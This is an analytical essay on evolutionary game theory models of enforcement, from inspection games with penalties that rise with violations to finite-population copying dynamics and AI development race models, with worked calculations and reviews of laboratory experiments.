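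In *A system dynamics model for a mixed-strategy game between police and driver* (1997), Kim and Kim conclude that players should not rely on the equilibrium when choosing what to do. The simulations support caution about how long adjustment takes. They are weaker evidence that higher penalties work in practice, because Kim and Kim chose the payoffs themselves and did not fit the model to data on drivers.

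### Fines that rise with violations

The 1995 model used only fixed penalties. Researchers in Wuhan later built similar simulations of pollution control and tried changing the penalty. Cai, Wang and Zeng (2008), in *Mixed-strategy game simulation on environmental pollution based on system dynamics*, found that the game kept fluctuating even though it had an equilibrium, and proposed a "double penalty" to stabilise it. *Research on the evolutionary game of environmental pollution in system dynamics model* (2011), from the same university, found no stable outcome under a fixed penalty. It proposed a "dynamic" penalty and a "restraining" penalty, each of which produced a stable outcome, and proved that this outcome was the Nash equilibrium in both cases, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone.

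Wang and Shi use a simple version of a changing fine. Each violator that an inspection catches pays (1−x)·Fmax, where Fmax is the maximum fine and 1−x is the share of firms that violate. If Fmax is 100, a caught firm pays 80 when 80 percent of firms violate and 10 when 10 percent do. The equation for compliance becomes:

dx/dt = x(1−x)[y·(1−x)·Fmax − c]

When the fine rises with violations, any rise in compliance lowers it and any fall raises it, which slows further change in either direction. A fixed fine lacks this effect, because the payoff gap between complying and violating depends only on the inspection share. The rising fine therefore makes the population spiral into the equilibrium instead of circling it in closed loops. With a maximum fine of 100, a small disturbance shrinks by about four-fifths in one time unit.

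Modellers have since applied the same formula to other industries. *Supervision for the Public Health Services for Older Adults* uses it for fraud by health providers, and *Modeling and simulation of railway safety management with public supervision* uses it for unsafe work on Chinese railways. The railway paper states that extensive research has confirmed the stabilizing effect of such penalties. The models described here show this effect, but only in simulated populations.

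The fine would also be hard to administer. A regulator has to know the current violation rate to set the fine, and its main evidence is its own inspections. Inspectors will overestimate the rate if they concentrate on suspicious firms and underestimate it if they miss half of all violations. A firm's fine would also depend on how many other firms broke the rule, which a court might find hard to justify.

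### What the rising fine adds in Wang and Shi's example

Wang and Shi simulated a fixed fine of 4 and rising fines with maximums of 6 and 100, and concluded that the rising fine controls pollution better. The percentages below come from solving their equations, with three more cases added to make the comparison fairer.

| Fine | Compliance | Inspection | What a caught violator pays |
|---|---|---|---|
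| Fixed at 4 | 75% on average | 87.5% on average | 4 |
| Fixed at 6 | 83% on average | 58% on average | 6 |
| Fixed at 10 | 90% on average | 35% on average | 10 |
| Rising, maximum 6 | 42% | 100% | 3.5 |
| Rising, maximum 16 | 75% | 87.5% | 4 |
| Rising, maximum 100 | 90% | 35% | 10 |

At an interior equilibrium, an inspection has to bring in as much as it costs. The government expects to collect (1−x)·Fmax from a share 1−x of the firms it inspects, so (1−x)²·Fmax = k. Solving for compliance gives:

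x = 1 − √(k/Fmax)

With k = 1 and a maximum of 100, the square root is 0.1, so compliance is 90 percent. The 10 percent of firms that violate face a fine of 10 if inspected. A violator's expected fine has to equal the compliance cost of 3.5, so 35 percent of governments inspect.

A fixed fine of 10 also gives average compliance of 1 − 1/10, or 90 percent, and average inspection of 3.5/10, or 35 percent. The results match because the fine affects the equilibrium only through the amount violators actually pay there, whether that amount is fixed by law or produced by a formula. Compliance is higher than under the fixed fine of 4 because violators pay 10 instead of 4. The fair comparison for a fixed fine of 4 is a rising fine with a maximum of 16, and both give 75 percent compliance.

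The rising fine with a maximum of 6 does worse because it has no interior equilibrium. The formula would put compliance at 59 percent, but violators would then pay about 2.4, less than the 3.5 it costs to comply, so firms would go on violating even if every government inspected. Compliance therefore falls to 42 percent, where 58 percent of firms violate and the fine reaches 3.5. Governments still gain by inspecting at that point, so they all keep doing it.

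If a law caps fines at 6, a fixed fine at the cap gives average compliance of 83 percent, about twice what the rising fine achieves with the same cap. The rising fine reaches its maximum only when every firm violates, so it needs a much higher maximum to have the same effect. In this example, it has an interior equilibrium only when the maximum is above 12.25 (the square of the compliance cost divided by the inspection cost).

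Even the increase to 90 percent depends on the government keeping the fines it collects. If it instead gains a fixed 4 from each violation it catches, compliance settles at 75 percent whether the maximum fine is 16 or 100. In the long run, the higher maximum only reduces inspection, from 87.5 to 14 percent. A fine that rises with violations still removes the cycles, but the penalty paradox applies to it as much as to a fixed fine.

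Shen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary game analysis of dangerous goods transportation in civil aviation*, find that a changing punishment leads to a stable outcome and that a higher level of that punishment increases compliance. The second finding compares one rising fine with another, so it cannot show whether a rising fine increases compliance more than a fixed one. A fixed fine might produce the same increase.

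Stability may still be worth having. Shi and colleagues argue that persistent swings create uncertainty for regulators and companies and weaken the credibility of policy. Neither their basic payoffs nor Wang and Shi's include these effects, and average payoffs over a loop are the same as at the equilibrium. Swings make no difference to average harm if harm is proportional to the share of violators, but they increase it if harm grows faster than that share. For example, if harm is proportional to the square of the share, average harm is almost twice as high in an industry that spends half its time at 1 percent violation and half at 49 percent as in one that stays at 25 percent.

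### Stable outcomes in coal mines and small firms

Safety modellers have also found stable outcomes in which rule-breaking is common. In *Analysis of Managing Safety in Small Enterprises*, a changing penalty leads to a state where the government does not inspect, employees report unsafe work, and half the firms operate safely. The paper says this is not the best outcome.

In October 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues published *Research on the Evolutionary Game of Safety Supervision in Coal Mining Enterprises*, which models mine workers who may follow safety rules and managers who may invest in safety. Under fixed rewards and fines, the share of workers who follow the rules and the share of managers who invest rise and fall in repeating cycles. When rewards and fines both grow with the share of unsafe workers, the simulation settles with 18 percent of workers following the rules and 47 percent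 of managers investing. Wang and colleagues judge this second scheme more effective at preventing accidents, but with the same parameter values, their formula for the fixed scheme gives an average of 71 percent of workers following the rules.

The 18 percent figure is doubtful, because solving the printed equations for the changing scheme gives 40 percent of workers following the rules, with every manager investing. With either figure, the scheme reduces safe behaviour in this example, and the case for it depends on treating a stable outcome as a good one.

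*Evolutionary Game Research on Symmetry of Workers' Behavior in Coal Mine Enterprises* (2019) models safety managers who earn part of their income from fines. A penalty that rises with violations reduces unsafe behaviour at first, but as workers become safer, the managers collect less and stop inspecting. The paper proposes rewarding both managers and workers more as behaviour improves. In the basic model, this corresponds to changing the regulator's payoffs so that inspecting can remain worthwhile even when there are few violations.

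A Chinese mining company, Tangkou Coal Industry, tried such a scheme in its machinery and electricity team. The team recorded between 170 and 220 violations a month from January to October 2017. The scheme began in November 2017, and by September 2018 the monthly count had fallen to about 60. Unusually for the models described here, the researchers could observe what happened after a company adopted their advice. But they report no comparison team, so other changes at the mine could explain the fall. Workers who stood to earn more from a good record also had a reason to hide violations. Because the scheme rewarded both workers and managers, the result can't show which reward mattered.

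### Evidence of cycles in real behaviour

Rauhut and Junker's Leipzig experiments provide some evidence on whether people cycle when they play an inspection game. Under each fine, the middle half of the round averages for theft or inspection spanned only 8 to 14 percentage points, whereas compliance in Wang and Shi's first run moves across 80 points. The narrow ranges fit the small swings in the researchers' simulations with some randomness, but they don't rule out cycles, because fifteen rounds may cover only part of a slow cycle and averaging over many groups can hide cycles that peak at different times.

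Researchers often describe real-world enforcement as cyclical. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2015), in *Historical evolution and benefit–cost explanation of periodical fluctuation in coal mine safety*, use an evolutionary game and a numerical example to explain periodic fluctuations in the supervision of Chinese coal mines. Sun, Fan and Yang (2022), in *An Evolutionary Game Analysis of Periodical Fluctuation in Food Safety Supervision*, call such fluctuations common and note that earlier research on China had mainly analysed them with statistical methods. Their simulations use the Sanlu milk powder scandal as a typical case. They find that simply raising rewards or punishments does not calm the fluctuations, which is consistent with the closed loops under a fixed fine.

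A model can reproduce a fluctuation without identifying its cause. *Developing a Dynamic Supervision Mechanism to Improve Construction Safety Investment Supervision Efficiency* describes a familiar sequence on Chinese building sites. After frequent accidents, the government inspects more often and contractors spend more on safety. As conditions improve, the government saves money by relaxing its supervision, and contractors cut their spending again. Shi and colleagues describe a similar pattern involving central and local governments, and cite earlier research that found enforcement campaigns followed by relaxation. They acknowledge that they had no dataset to validate their model.

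In these accounts, an accident or a worsening environment prompts the government to act. In the basic model, the cycle can occur without an accident because regulators respond only to how profitable inspections are. The two explanations lead to different policies. If accidents drive the cycle, a regulator could break it by keeping its inspection budget steady after public attention fades, while a fine that rises with violations would do little to stop the budget from changing with news coverage.

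Data on timing could help show whether cycles of enforcement arise from the dynamics in the model or from outside causes. In the basic model, inspection peaks as compliance rises through its average level, and is already partway down when compliance peaks. This order should repeat in each cycle, even without a major accident. Surges in inspection that follow only accidents or political campaigns would point to a cause outside the model. A test would also need a measure of compliance that does not depend on the number of inspections, since an agency that inspects more will usually record more violations even if firms behave the same way.

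## Learning by copying when there are few developers and one regulator

The replicator equation describes populations so large that chance averages out. In an industry with few companies, one unusual decision can change what everyone else sees. Many evolutionary models of AI safety therefore follow a fixed number of players who copy each other with some randomness. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) worked out this method for populations of any size in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*.

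### The copying rule

At each step, the model picks one player at random, A, and a second from the same population, B. Player A compares their payoffs, πA and πB, and switches to B's strategy with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(πB − πA)))

Researchers call this the Fermi rule, because physicists use a function of the same shape. The selection strength, β, sets how much the payoff difference matters. If B earns 1 more than A, then A copies B with probability 0.88 at β = 2 and 0.5025 at β = 0.01. A's choice in the second case is nearly random, since A would copy a player who earned 1 less almost as often.

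The formula uses only the product of β and the payoff gap, so the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the payoffs. Alalawi and colleagues use β = 0.1 with costs and benefits mostly between 0.5 and 5, so players copy someone who earns 1 more with probability 0.525. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) uses β = 1 with a prize of 10,000 that can be won in 100 rounds. At that β, a player is practically certain to copy someone who earns 10 more.

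In a large population, the Fermi rule changes a strategy's share at a speed proportional to tanh(β × payoff gap/2), which rises with the gap and then levels off. The rule matches the replicator equation only while β times the gap is small. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) equates the Fermi rule at β = 1 with the replicator equation, but *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) points out that the two differ even in an infinitely large population.

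### Fixation and rare mutation

Copying alone eventually leaves everyone using the same strategy. To restart the process, modellers add a mutation rate, μ, at which a player switches at random. They then calculate the fixation probability, ρ, which is the chance that a single player with a new strategy ends up converting the whole population. With N players,

ρ = 1/(1 + Σ (i from 1 to N−1) Π (j from 1 to i) e^(−β·g(j)))

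Here g(j) is the new strategy's payoff advantage when j players use it. Each factor e^(−β·g(j)) compares the chance that the strategy loses a user at that point with the chance that it gains one. If the advantage is always g, the formula becomes

ρ = (1 − e^(−βg))/(1 − e^(−βgN))

and if the strategies pay the same, ρ = 1/N.

These probabilities depend strongly on population size. At β = 0.1, where copying is only weakly selective, a strategy whose payoff is higher by 1 takes over a population of 100 with probability 9.5 percent, and one whose payoff is lower by 1 does so about once in 200,000 attempts. In a population of five, the probabilities are 24 and 16 percent, so the worse strategy takes over about two-thirds as often as the better one.

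Finally, the model assumes that mutations are so rare that each new strategy takes over or dies out before the next one appears. The population is then uniform almost all the time, so the model reduces to the uniform states and the probabilities of jumping between them. Its output is the long-run share of time the population spends in each state.

### The inspection game with 100 players and with five

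We can apply this method to the earlier worked example, in which complying costs 2, the fine is 8, an inspection costs 1, catching a violation is worth 4 to the regulator, and inspections never miss one. We set β to 0.1 and assume that each side tries something new equally often.

When all 100 developers violate and none of the 100 regulators inspect, a regulator that begins inspecting gains 3, and inspection takes over with probability 0.26. A developer that then switches to complying gains 6, and compliance takes over with probability 0.45. Once everyone complies, a regulator saves 1 by stopping inspections, but this takes over with probability only 0.095. A developer then saves 2 by violating, and violation takes over with probability 0.18, which returns both populations to their starting state. The populations spend 48 percent of their time with full compliance and full inspection because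 they leave that state most slowly.

The table gives the long-run averages, and shows what happens when the catch reward, R, doubles from 4 to 8.

| | Compliance, R = 4 | Inspection, R = 4 | Compliance, R = 8 | Inspection, R = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of the basic model | 75% | 25% | 87.5% | 25% |
| 100 developers, 100 regulators | 73% | 58% | 79% | 63% |
| 5 developers, 5 regulators | 66% | 54% | 70% | 60% |
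| 5 developers, 1 regulator | 64% | 50% | 64% | 50% |

The finite-population method more than doubles the predicted inspection rate without any change in payoffs. It also weakens the penalty paradox. With 100 players on each side, doubling the fine raises compliance from 73 to 76 percent and lowers inspection only from 58 to 56 percent. If β is very high, every profitable change takes over almost at once, and the population divides its time equally among the four states, so compliance and inspection both average 50 percent regardless of the exact costs and fines.

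The bottom row shows the case of a single regulator. When N = 1, the fixation formula always gives 1, because the regulator is the whole population and a single switch changes all of it. The regulator therefore inspects at random half the time, whatever the inspection cost or catch reward. This is an unintended result of applying a copying rule to an agency that has nobody to copy.

### When developers' payoffs depend on each other

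In the inspection game, a developer's payoff doesn't depend on what other developers do. In games where it does, changing the number of players can reverse the result. Suppose two safe developers competing with each other earn 6 each, because customers trust the technology, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. When a safe developer competes with an unsafe one, the safe one earns 1 and the unsafe one earns 4.

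Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive a condition for which of two strategies a population uses more often in the long run. For these payoffs, safety is the more common strategy if N × (6 + 1 − 4 − 2) is greater than 2 × (6 − 2), which requires more than eight developers. At β = 1, a population of five is safe 18 percent of the time, and a population of 100 is safe nearly all the time.

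The reason is that no company competes with itself. If two of five developers are safe, each safe one has one safe rival out of four and each unsafe one has two, so safe developers average a payoff of 2.25 and unsafe ones 3. If 40 of 100 are safe, both types face almost the same mix of rivals, and safe developers average slightly more, 2.97 against 2.81.

An unsafe industry can also take a very long time to become safe. In the population of 100, the strategy of a single safe developer has about a one in 700 million chance of spreading to all 99 unsafe ones. The model's long-run prediction that such an industry is nearly always safe therefore doesn't apply to the next ten years if the industry starts out unsafe.

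### Who copies whom in the AI industry

Alalawi and colleagues use populations of 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators, but frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and each jurisdiction usually has one regulator. One could justify the model by treating regulators as private audit firms, which can watch and imitate each other. Alalawi and colleagues mention private auditors as a possibility, and they also suggest modelling competition between regulatory blocs that copy whichever bloc does best. But there are only a few blocs, and changing a law can take years, so this population would also be small and would adapt slowly.

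The number of developers may not be the right measure of population size. In *The Two Genie Game*, Lewis-Sandy (2026) studies whether users of an approval-seeking AI system will switch to one that audits its own harm, and treats population size as the number of people who make independent comparisons. If many people hear the same stories, the effective population is small. Similarly, five companies that all follow the same market leader may behave like a population of fewer than five. Counting every product team separately would not help much if the teams share a safety policy.

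Copying under the Fermi rule also requires a developer to know what a rival does and what the rival earns from it. A company can read another's published safety tests, but it can rarely see the full safety budget, and it is even less likely to know how much profit that budget costs or protects.

Even visible payoffs can mislead, because the models use average payoffs while real companies see individual outcomes. If regulators inspect 30 percent of developers in the worked example, a violator's expected fine is 2.4, so complying at a cost of 2 pays better on average. But the 70 percent of violators who escape look 2 better off than a complier, while the 30 percent who are caught look 6 worse off. If 100 compliers each look at a violator and 100 violators each look at a complier, then at β = 1 about 62 compliers switch to violating and only about 38 violators switch to complying, so violation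 spreads even though it pays less on average.

The Fermi rule causes this because it levels off, so seeing a loss of 6 is less than three times as persuasive as seeing a gain of 2. At β = 0.1 the effect disappears, and compliance spreads slowly. More frequent inspection also removes the effect. If regulators inspect 60 percent of developers and the fine is 4, the expected fine is still 2.4, but at β = 1 about 58 violators switch to complying for every 42 compliers who switch to violating. If developers copy strongly based on visible results, rare and heavy fines deter them less than frequent and modest ones with the same expected value. Serious AI accidents would presumably be rarer than fines, which makes the problem worse.

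Companies also plan ahead, which a copying model leaves out. A developer that expects inspections to increase after a scandal can start complying before the increase. Developers can also lobby for a lower fine or a smaller inspection budget, or move to another jurisdiction. In the model, the fine and the inspection cost are fixed numbers that no player can influence.

### How people switch strategies

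Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues measured how people change strategy in a laboratory game (*Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, 2010). They put 400 students in groups of 16 to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting but everyone earns more if all cooperate. Students played 25 rounds with four neighbours on a grid and saw each neighbour's choice and earnings. The neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups and changed every round in the other 10.

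In the groups with fixed neighbours, 62 percent of choices at the start were consistent with copying the most successful neighbour, and the share that this rule did not explain shrank by about 4 percent a round. Students were more likely to switch when a neighbour with the other strategy had earned more. The Fermi rule fitted best with β = 1.20 and payoffs in euros, so a student would copy someone who had earned €1 more with probability 0.77.

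The students' behaviour fit the assumption of rare mutation poorly. Even when all four neighbours had made the same choice as them, students switched about a quarter of the time (28 percent of cooperators, though from only 45 cases, and 25 percent of defectors). If five developers in a uniform industry each switched that often, the chance of at least one switching in a given round would be more than three-quarters. The long-run shares in the AI models depend on the population being uniform almost all the time.

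A later analysis of the same data casts doubt on the copying as well. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, noticed that defecting was nearly always the most profitable choice in the neighbourhood, so anyone who defected for any reason looked like an imitator. When the researchers randomly reassigned neighbours in the data, apparent imitation fell only slightly, although the difference was statistically significant. They also found that students responded to their own last move. When more neighbours had cooperated, students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again, while those who had just defected were less likely to cooperate.

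Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* simulated players who always copy the most successful neighbour, and cooperation ended up either at zero or close to 100 percent, never at the level that real participants showed. In *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014), reinforcement learning, in which players repeat whatever has worked for them, was the only rule that reproduced all the experimental results. These findings don't show how a company's board decides on a safety budget. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the link between short experiments and long-term dynamics as an open question. Its lead author helped to build many of the AI models.

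### Bad strategies that survive

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, prove that strictly dominated strategies survive in some games under any learning rule that meets four mild conditions. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy gives a higher payoff whatever everyone else does. The conditions are that behaviour changes smoothly as payoffs change, strategies with higher payoffs tend to grow, the population does not stop while someone could still gain by switching, and players sometimes adopt a good strategy that nobody is using. The result means that competition will not always remove practices that clearly lose money, contrary to a common defence of evolutionary models, which holds that it will do so however firms learn.

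One of their examples starts from a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss lowers a player's payoff more than a win raises it, so the population keeps cycling. They add a fourth strategy, a "feeble twin" of scissors, whose payoff is always slightly lower than that of scissors. Whenever scissors does well, the twin also does better than most alternatives, and some players switch to it. Players shift toward another strategy before scissors can displace the twin, so the twin's share keeps returning to more than a sixth of the population.

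Pure copying under the replicator equation eliminates dominated strategies, but Hofbauer and Sandholm show that these strategies can survive if players occasionally choose a strategy directly instead of copying it. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) finds reasonable copying rules, favouring rare or common strategies, under which dominated strategies survive even when players only copy.

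The basic inspection game has only two strategies on each side, and neither is dominated in the interesting case. But the game cycles, and real developers have more than two options. If enforcement keeps rising and falling, an industry could keep using a safety test that costs slightly more than another and finds no more problems. A practice's survival is therefore weak evidence that it works. Hofbauer and Sandholm don't expect people to use strategies they know are dominated, so the result matters most where companies can't easily compare their options.

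### Unequal networks of developers

The models so far assume that every developer is equally likely to meet every other. Cimpeanu and colleagues instead place between 100 and 1,024 developers on networks where each one competes with and copies only its neighbours. The developers race for a prize and can go faster by ignoring safety. On a square grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the results barely differ from random pairing. On networks where a few hubs have many links and most developers have few, unsafe development becomes much less common in short races where safety would be better for the group.

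Payoffs add up over links, so a hub, which takes part in more races than its neighbours, earns more in total and attracts imitators. Being copied makes a safe hub more successful, but it makes an unsafe hub less successful because its imitators become unsafe rivals. Cimpeanu and colleagues also force some developers to stay safe permanently. In long races, doing this to the largest hub alone, 0.1 percent of the population, usually makes everyone safe, even where the model's developers would do better by taking risks.

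These results suggest that a regulator could concentrate on a few influential companies. But when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's payoff by its number of links, the benefit of hubs nearly disappears. So the policy lesson depends on whether a company with ten competitors earns ten times as much from competing as a company with one, which is an empirical question. The network also has to be large. Five frontier developers that all compete with each other have no hub, although a few of them might be hubs in a wider network that includes the thousands of companies building on their models.

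Laboratory evidence is of little help here. Grujić and colleagues found no difference in behaviour between students with fixed neighbours and students whose neighbours changed every round. This counts against the general claim that network structure promotes cooperation, but the students played on a square grid, where Cimpeanu and colleagues also find that structure has almost no effect.

### One organisation learning by trial and error

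The best defence of these models for a single regulator is that the replicator equation does not require copying at all. Suppose a regulator inspects with probability y and rates each outcome between 0 and 1. After each decision, it becomes a little more likely to repeat what it just did, in proportion to the rating. If it inspects and rates the outcome u₁, y rises by δ·u₁·(1−y), where δ is a small learning rate. If it does not inspect and rates the outcome u₀, y falls by δ·u₀·y. It inspects with probability y and holds back with probability 1−y, so the average change is

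y·δ·u₁·(1−y) − (1−y)·δ·u₀·y = δ·y(1−y)(u₁ − u₀)

This is the replicator equation for one organisation. It requires no peers and no information about anyone else's payoffs, and it fits the experiments in which reinforcement learning explained behaviour best. However, the equation describes the average of many small adjustments. A regulator that makes a handful of major inspection decisions a year would take a long time to get near that average, and luck would matter a great deal in the meantime.

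In newer simulations, the regulator also learns. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) models one regulator and 80 firms that use Q-learning, a method that keeps a running score of how well each action has worked in each situation. The firms also copy profitable competitors. The regulator can tighten or relax the legal limit, change the number of audits, or do nothing. Compared with fixed rules that firms can read precisely, the learning regulator reduces an index of consumer harm from 0.202 to 0.183 and the rate of formal violations from 27 to 18.5 percent.

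The learning regulator also changes the rules constantly, with a score for rule changes of 3.1, against 0.24 for a regulator that follows a simple updating formula. A third design, which randomises audits and intervenes when measured harm is high, makes very few rule changes and results in less harm than the learning regulator. He suggests that the learning regulator may have had too little training, and states that every number in the simulation is synthetic. Still, the simulation can represent a single agency without assuming a population of 100.

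Modellers can also check whether a prediction holds under several learning rules. Traulsen and Hauert report that many copying processes give the same fixation probabilities when selection is weak, which suggests that the choice among them matters little in that case. But Traulsen and colleagues warn that the selection they measured in students may be too strong for weak-selection results to apply.

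In the inspection game, the replicator equation and random copying among five or more regulators both predict that a higher catch reward increases compliance. The prediction also holds on average for a regulator that learns by trial and error, because its average behavior follows the replicator equation. The predicted inspection rate is much less reliable, because changing only the method moves it from 25 to 58 percent.

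## Developers racing each other

In a race, a developer can lose the whole prize to a rival that gains speed by skipping its safety tests, whereas in the inspection game it loses nothing when a rival skips them. Han, Pereira and colleagues modelled such a race in *To regulate or not* (2019), and much of the later work on AI safety in this field builds on the version they published in 2020.

### The race model

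Two developers compete to be the first to dominate an area of AI, which takes W development steps. A safe developer completes one step per round, at a safety cost of c per step. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and moves s times as fast, so it finishes in W/s rounds. Each round, the two share a market revenue, b, in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize, B, which they split if they finish together.

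An unsafe developer also has a probability p_r of suffering a disaster that wipes out everything it earned from the race. A developer that is unsafe only half the time faces half that risk.

Each round, there is also a fixed chance that someone discovers the unsafe work, and the developer then earns no revenue for that round. This chance doesn't depend on how many developers are unsafe. The model therefore treats enforcement as Becker did, and the penalty paradox can't arise in it. Some later models add regulators or private auditors who react.

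Han and colleagues mostly use c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000. In a short race of 100 steps, the prize B is worth 100 per round, so the revenue b of 4 hardly matters. One hundred developers race in pairs and copy each other's strategies under the Fermi rule. Each developer is always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, meaning that it starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. The conditional strategy makes little difference in a short race, because an unsafe rival gains a lead in the first round and keeps it.

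### Where the two thresholds come from

The thresholds for a short race follow from the prize alone. The table gives a developer's average payoff per round.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | B/(2W) | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | (1 − p_r)·s·B/W | (1 − p_r)·s·B/(2W) |

The factor s appears because an unsafe developer collects the prize after fewer rounds, so each round is worth more.

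To find out when developers would be better off if all were safe, we compare the top left cell with the bottom right one. Safety gives the higher payoff when 1 is greater than (1 − p_r)·s, which means

p_r > 1 − 1/s

To find out which behaviour spreads, suppose that half the population is safe and half is unsafe, so a developer is equally likely to meet either type. Safe developers then do better on average if the top row adds up to more than the bottom row:

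B/(2W) > (1 − p_r)·(s·B/W + s·B/(2W))

Multiplying both sides by 2W/B gives 1 > 3s·(1 − p_r), or

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

In a large population, this condition also determines whether a single safe developer is more likely to convert an unsafe population than a single unsafe developer is to convert a safe one.

With s = 1.5, the risk thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Developers are better off if all are safe when the risk is above 0.78, and if all are unsafe when it is below 0.33. In both cases, learning leads them to the better outcome. Between the thresholds is the dilemma zone, where they would do better if all were safe but learning leads them to be unsafe. At a risk of 0.6, for example, the payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma: two safe developers get 50 each, two unsafe ones get 30 each, and an unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 60 while the safe one gets nothing.

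A risk above 0.78 does not guarantee safety, because a safe developer still wins nothing against an unsafe one. Under the replicator equation, an industry facing a risk of 0.9 becomes safe only if more than about 18 percent of developers are safe at the start. The finite population crosses this threshold by chance, which may take a very long time.

### More developers and longer races

With N developers in each race, the lower threshold stays the same, but the upper one rises to

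1 − 1/(N·H_N·s), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

For five developers and s = 1.5, this is 0.94, so the dilemma zone covers most of the possible risks. A safe developer can win a share of the prize only if everyone else in the race is also safe, which becomes less likely as the group grows.

That calculation draws each group of five from a population of 100. If the five are the whole industry, the result is more extreme. At a risk of 0.9, five safe developers get 20 each. If one becomes unsafe, its average payoff falls to 15, but the other four get nothing. Under a copying rule, those four compare their zeros with the 15 and imitate the unsafe developer, even though the switch made it worse off. Counting only the prize, they would imitate it at any risk below 1. At a risk of 0.9, a company that compared its own options instead of copying the leader would stay safe, so this prediction depends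 heavily on the learning rule.

Long races reverse the dilemma. If the race takes a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and yearly revenue matters more than winning. Each developer's share of that revenue is 2, and safety costs half of it. If nobody discovers unsafe work, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones up to a risk of 0.5. But learning favours conditionally safe developers over unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the industry can therefore stay safe even though its members would earn more if they all took the risk. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should promote risk-taking in such cases.

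### When a fine counts as over-regulation

Suppose a regulator in the short race fines unsafe developers an average of 80 per round. Safety is then the better choice whatever the rival does, whether the risk is 0.2 or 0.6. All developers become safe and earn 50, so nobody pays the fine.

At a risk of 0.6, two unsafe developers would have earned 30 each without the fine, so it makes them each better off by 20. At a risk of 0.2, they would have earned 60 each, so the fine makes them each worse off by 10. An early version of the model, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), uses the term "over-regulation" for preventing unsafe development below the lower threshold.

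A rule can count as over-regulation in the model even if it bans very dangerous conduct. This happens at a risk of 0.3, where nearly one unsafe developer in three has a disaster and loses everything it gained from the race. The model defines "social welfare" as the average payoff of the developers, so it leaves out harm to users, bystanders and taxpayers.

It is easy to add them. Let h be the harm that a disaster does to outsiders, as a multiple of what the developer itself loses when all developers are unsafe. The lower threshold then becomes

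p_r > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h)

The threshold falls from 33 to 17 percent if outsiders lose as much as the developer does, and to 3 percent if they lose ten times as much. Outsiders can also gain from getting useful AI sooner, which would raise the threshold. Judging whether a safety rule is excessive for society requires estimating both effects, and the model includes neither.

Han and colleagues examine what they call collective risk, in which a disaster harms only the rival developers in the same race. This leaves the short-race thresholds unchanged, because a safe developer that is losing to an unsafe one has almost nothing left to lose. The finding supports their claim that the result holds when developers share the damage, but the model does not include damage to the public.

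The lower threshold also depends on measuring payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones, but in the model it is worth 1.5 times as much because they get it sooner. This makes sense if each winner then enters another race of the same kind. If developers instead care about their total earnings from a single race, they are better off when everyone is safe, provided there is any risk of disaster. The lower threshold then drops to zero and the upper one to 0.67, whatever the value of s. Over-regulation, in the model's sense, would then be impossible in a short race.

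### Punishing unsafe developers or rewarding safe ones

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) extended the race model in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* to compare punishments with rewards. They found that punishment can slow down unsafe developers but can also reduce innovation through over-regulation. Rewarding developers that follow safety measures avoids over-regulation and, in several scenarios, can speed up development while keeping it safe.

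A calculation with the short race shows how this can happen. Suppose a punishment slows unsafe developers to the speed of safe ones, or a reward speeds safe developers up to the unsafe developers' speed of 1.5. Either policy makes safety the better choice at both risk levels in the table, which shows each developer's payoff per round.

| Disaster risk | No policy | Unsafe developers slowed down | Safe developers sped up |
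|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 | 50 | 75 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 50 | 75 |

The punishment makes developers act safely by removing the benefit of speed, which is a loss when the risk is low. The reward removes the risk without losing the speed.

But the last column leaves out what the reward costs. A government might speed up safe developers by giving them computing power or by reviewing their products faster, both of which cost money. At a risk of 0.2, the reward beats having no policy only if it costs less than 15 per developer per round. The reward also works only if money can speed up safe development. A subsidy won't shorten a safety test that requires watching how a system behaves over six months. Another proposal for avoiding over-regulation is to punish only developers that break a voluntary pledge.

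### Testing the race on people

Fernández Domingos and Han published the main behavioural test of the model, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in July 2026. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played one race against one other person, with each acting as a company developing a technology.

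In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. An unsafe choice also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a safe choice. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. A winning or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose all points from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

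If we apply the race model's two comparisons to players who are always safe or always unsafe, the dilemma zone in this game covers maximum risks from 13 to 66 percent. Of the three treatments, one is therefore below the zone, one inside it and one above it.

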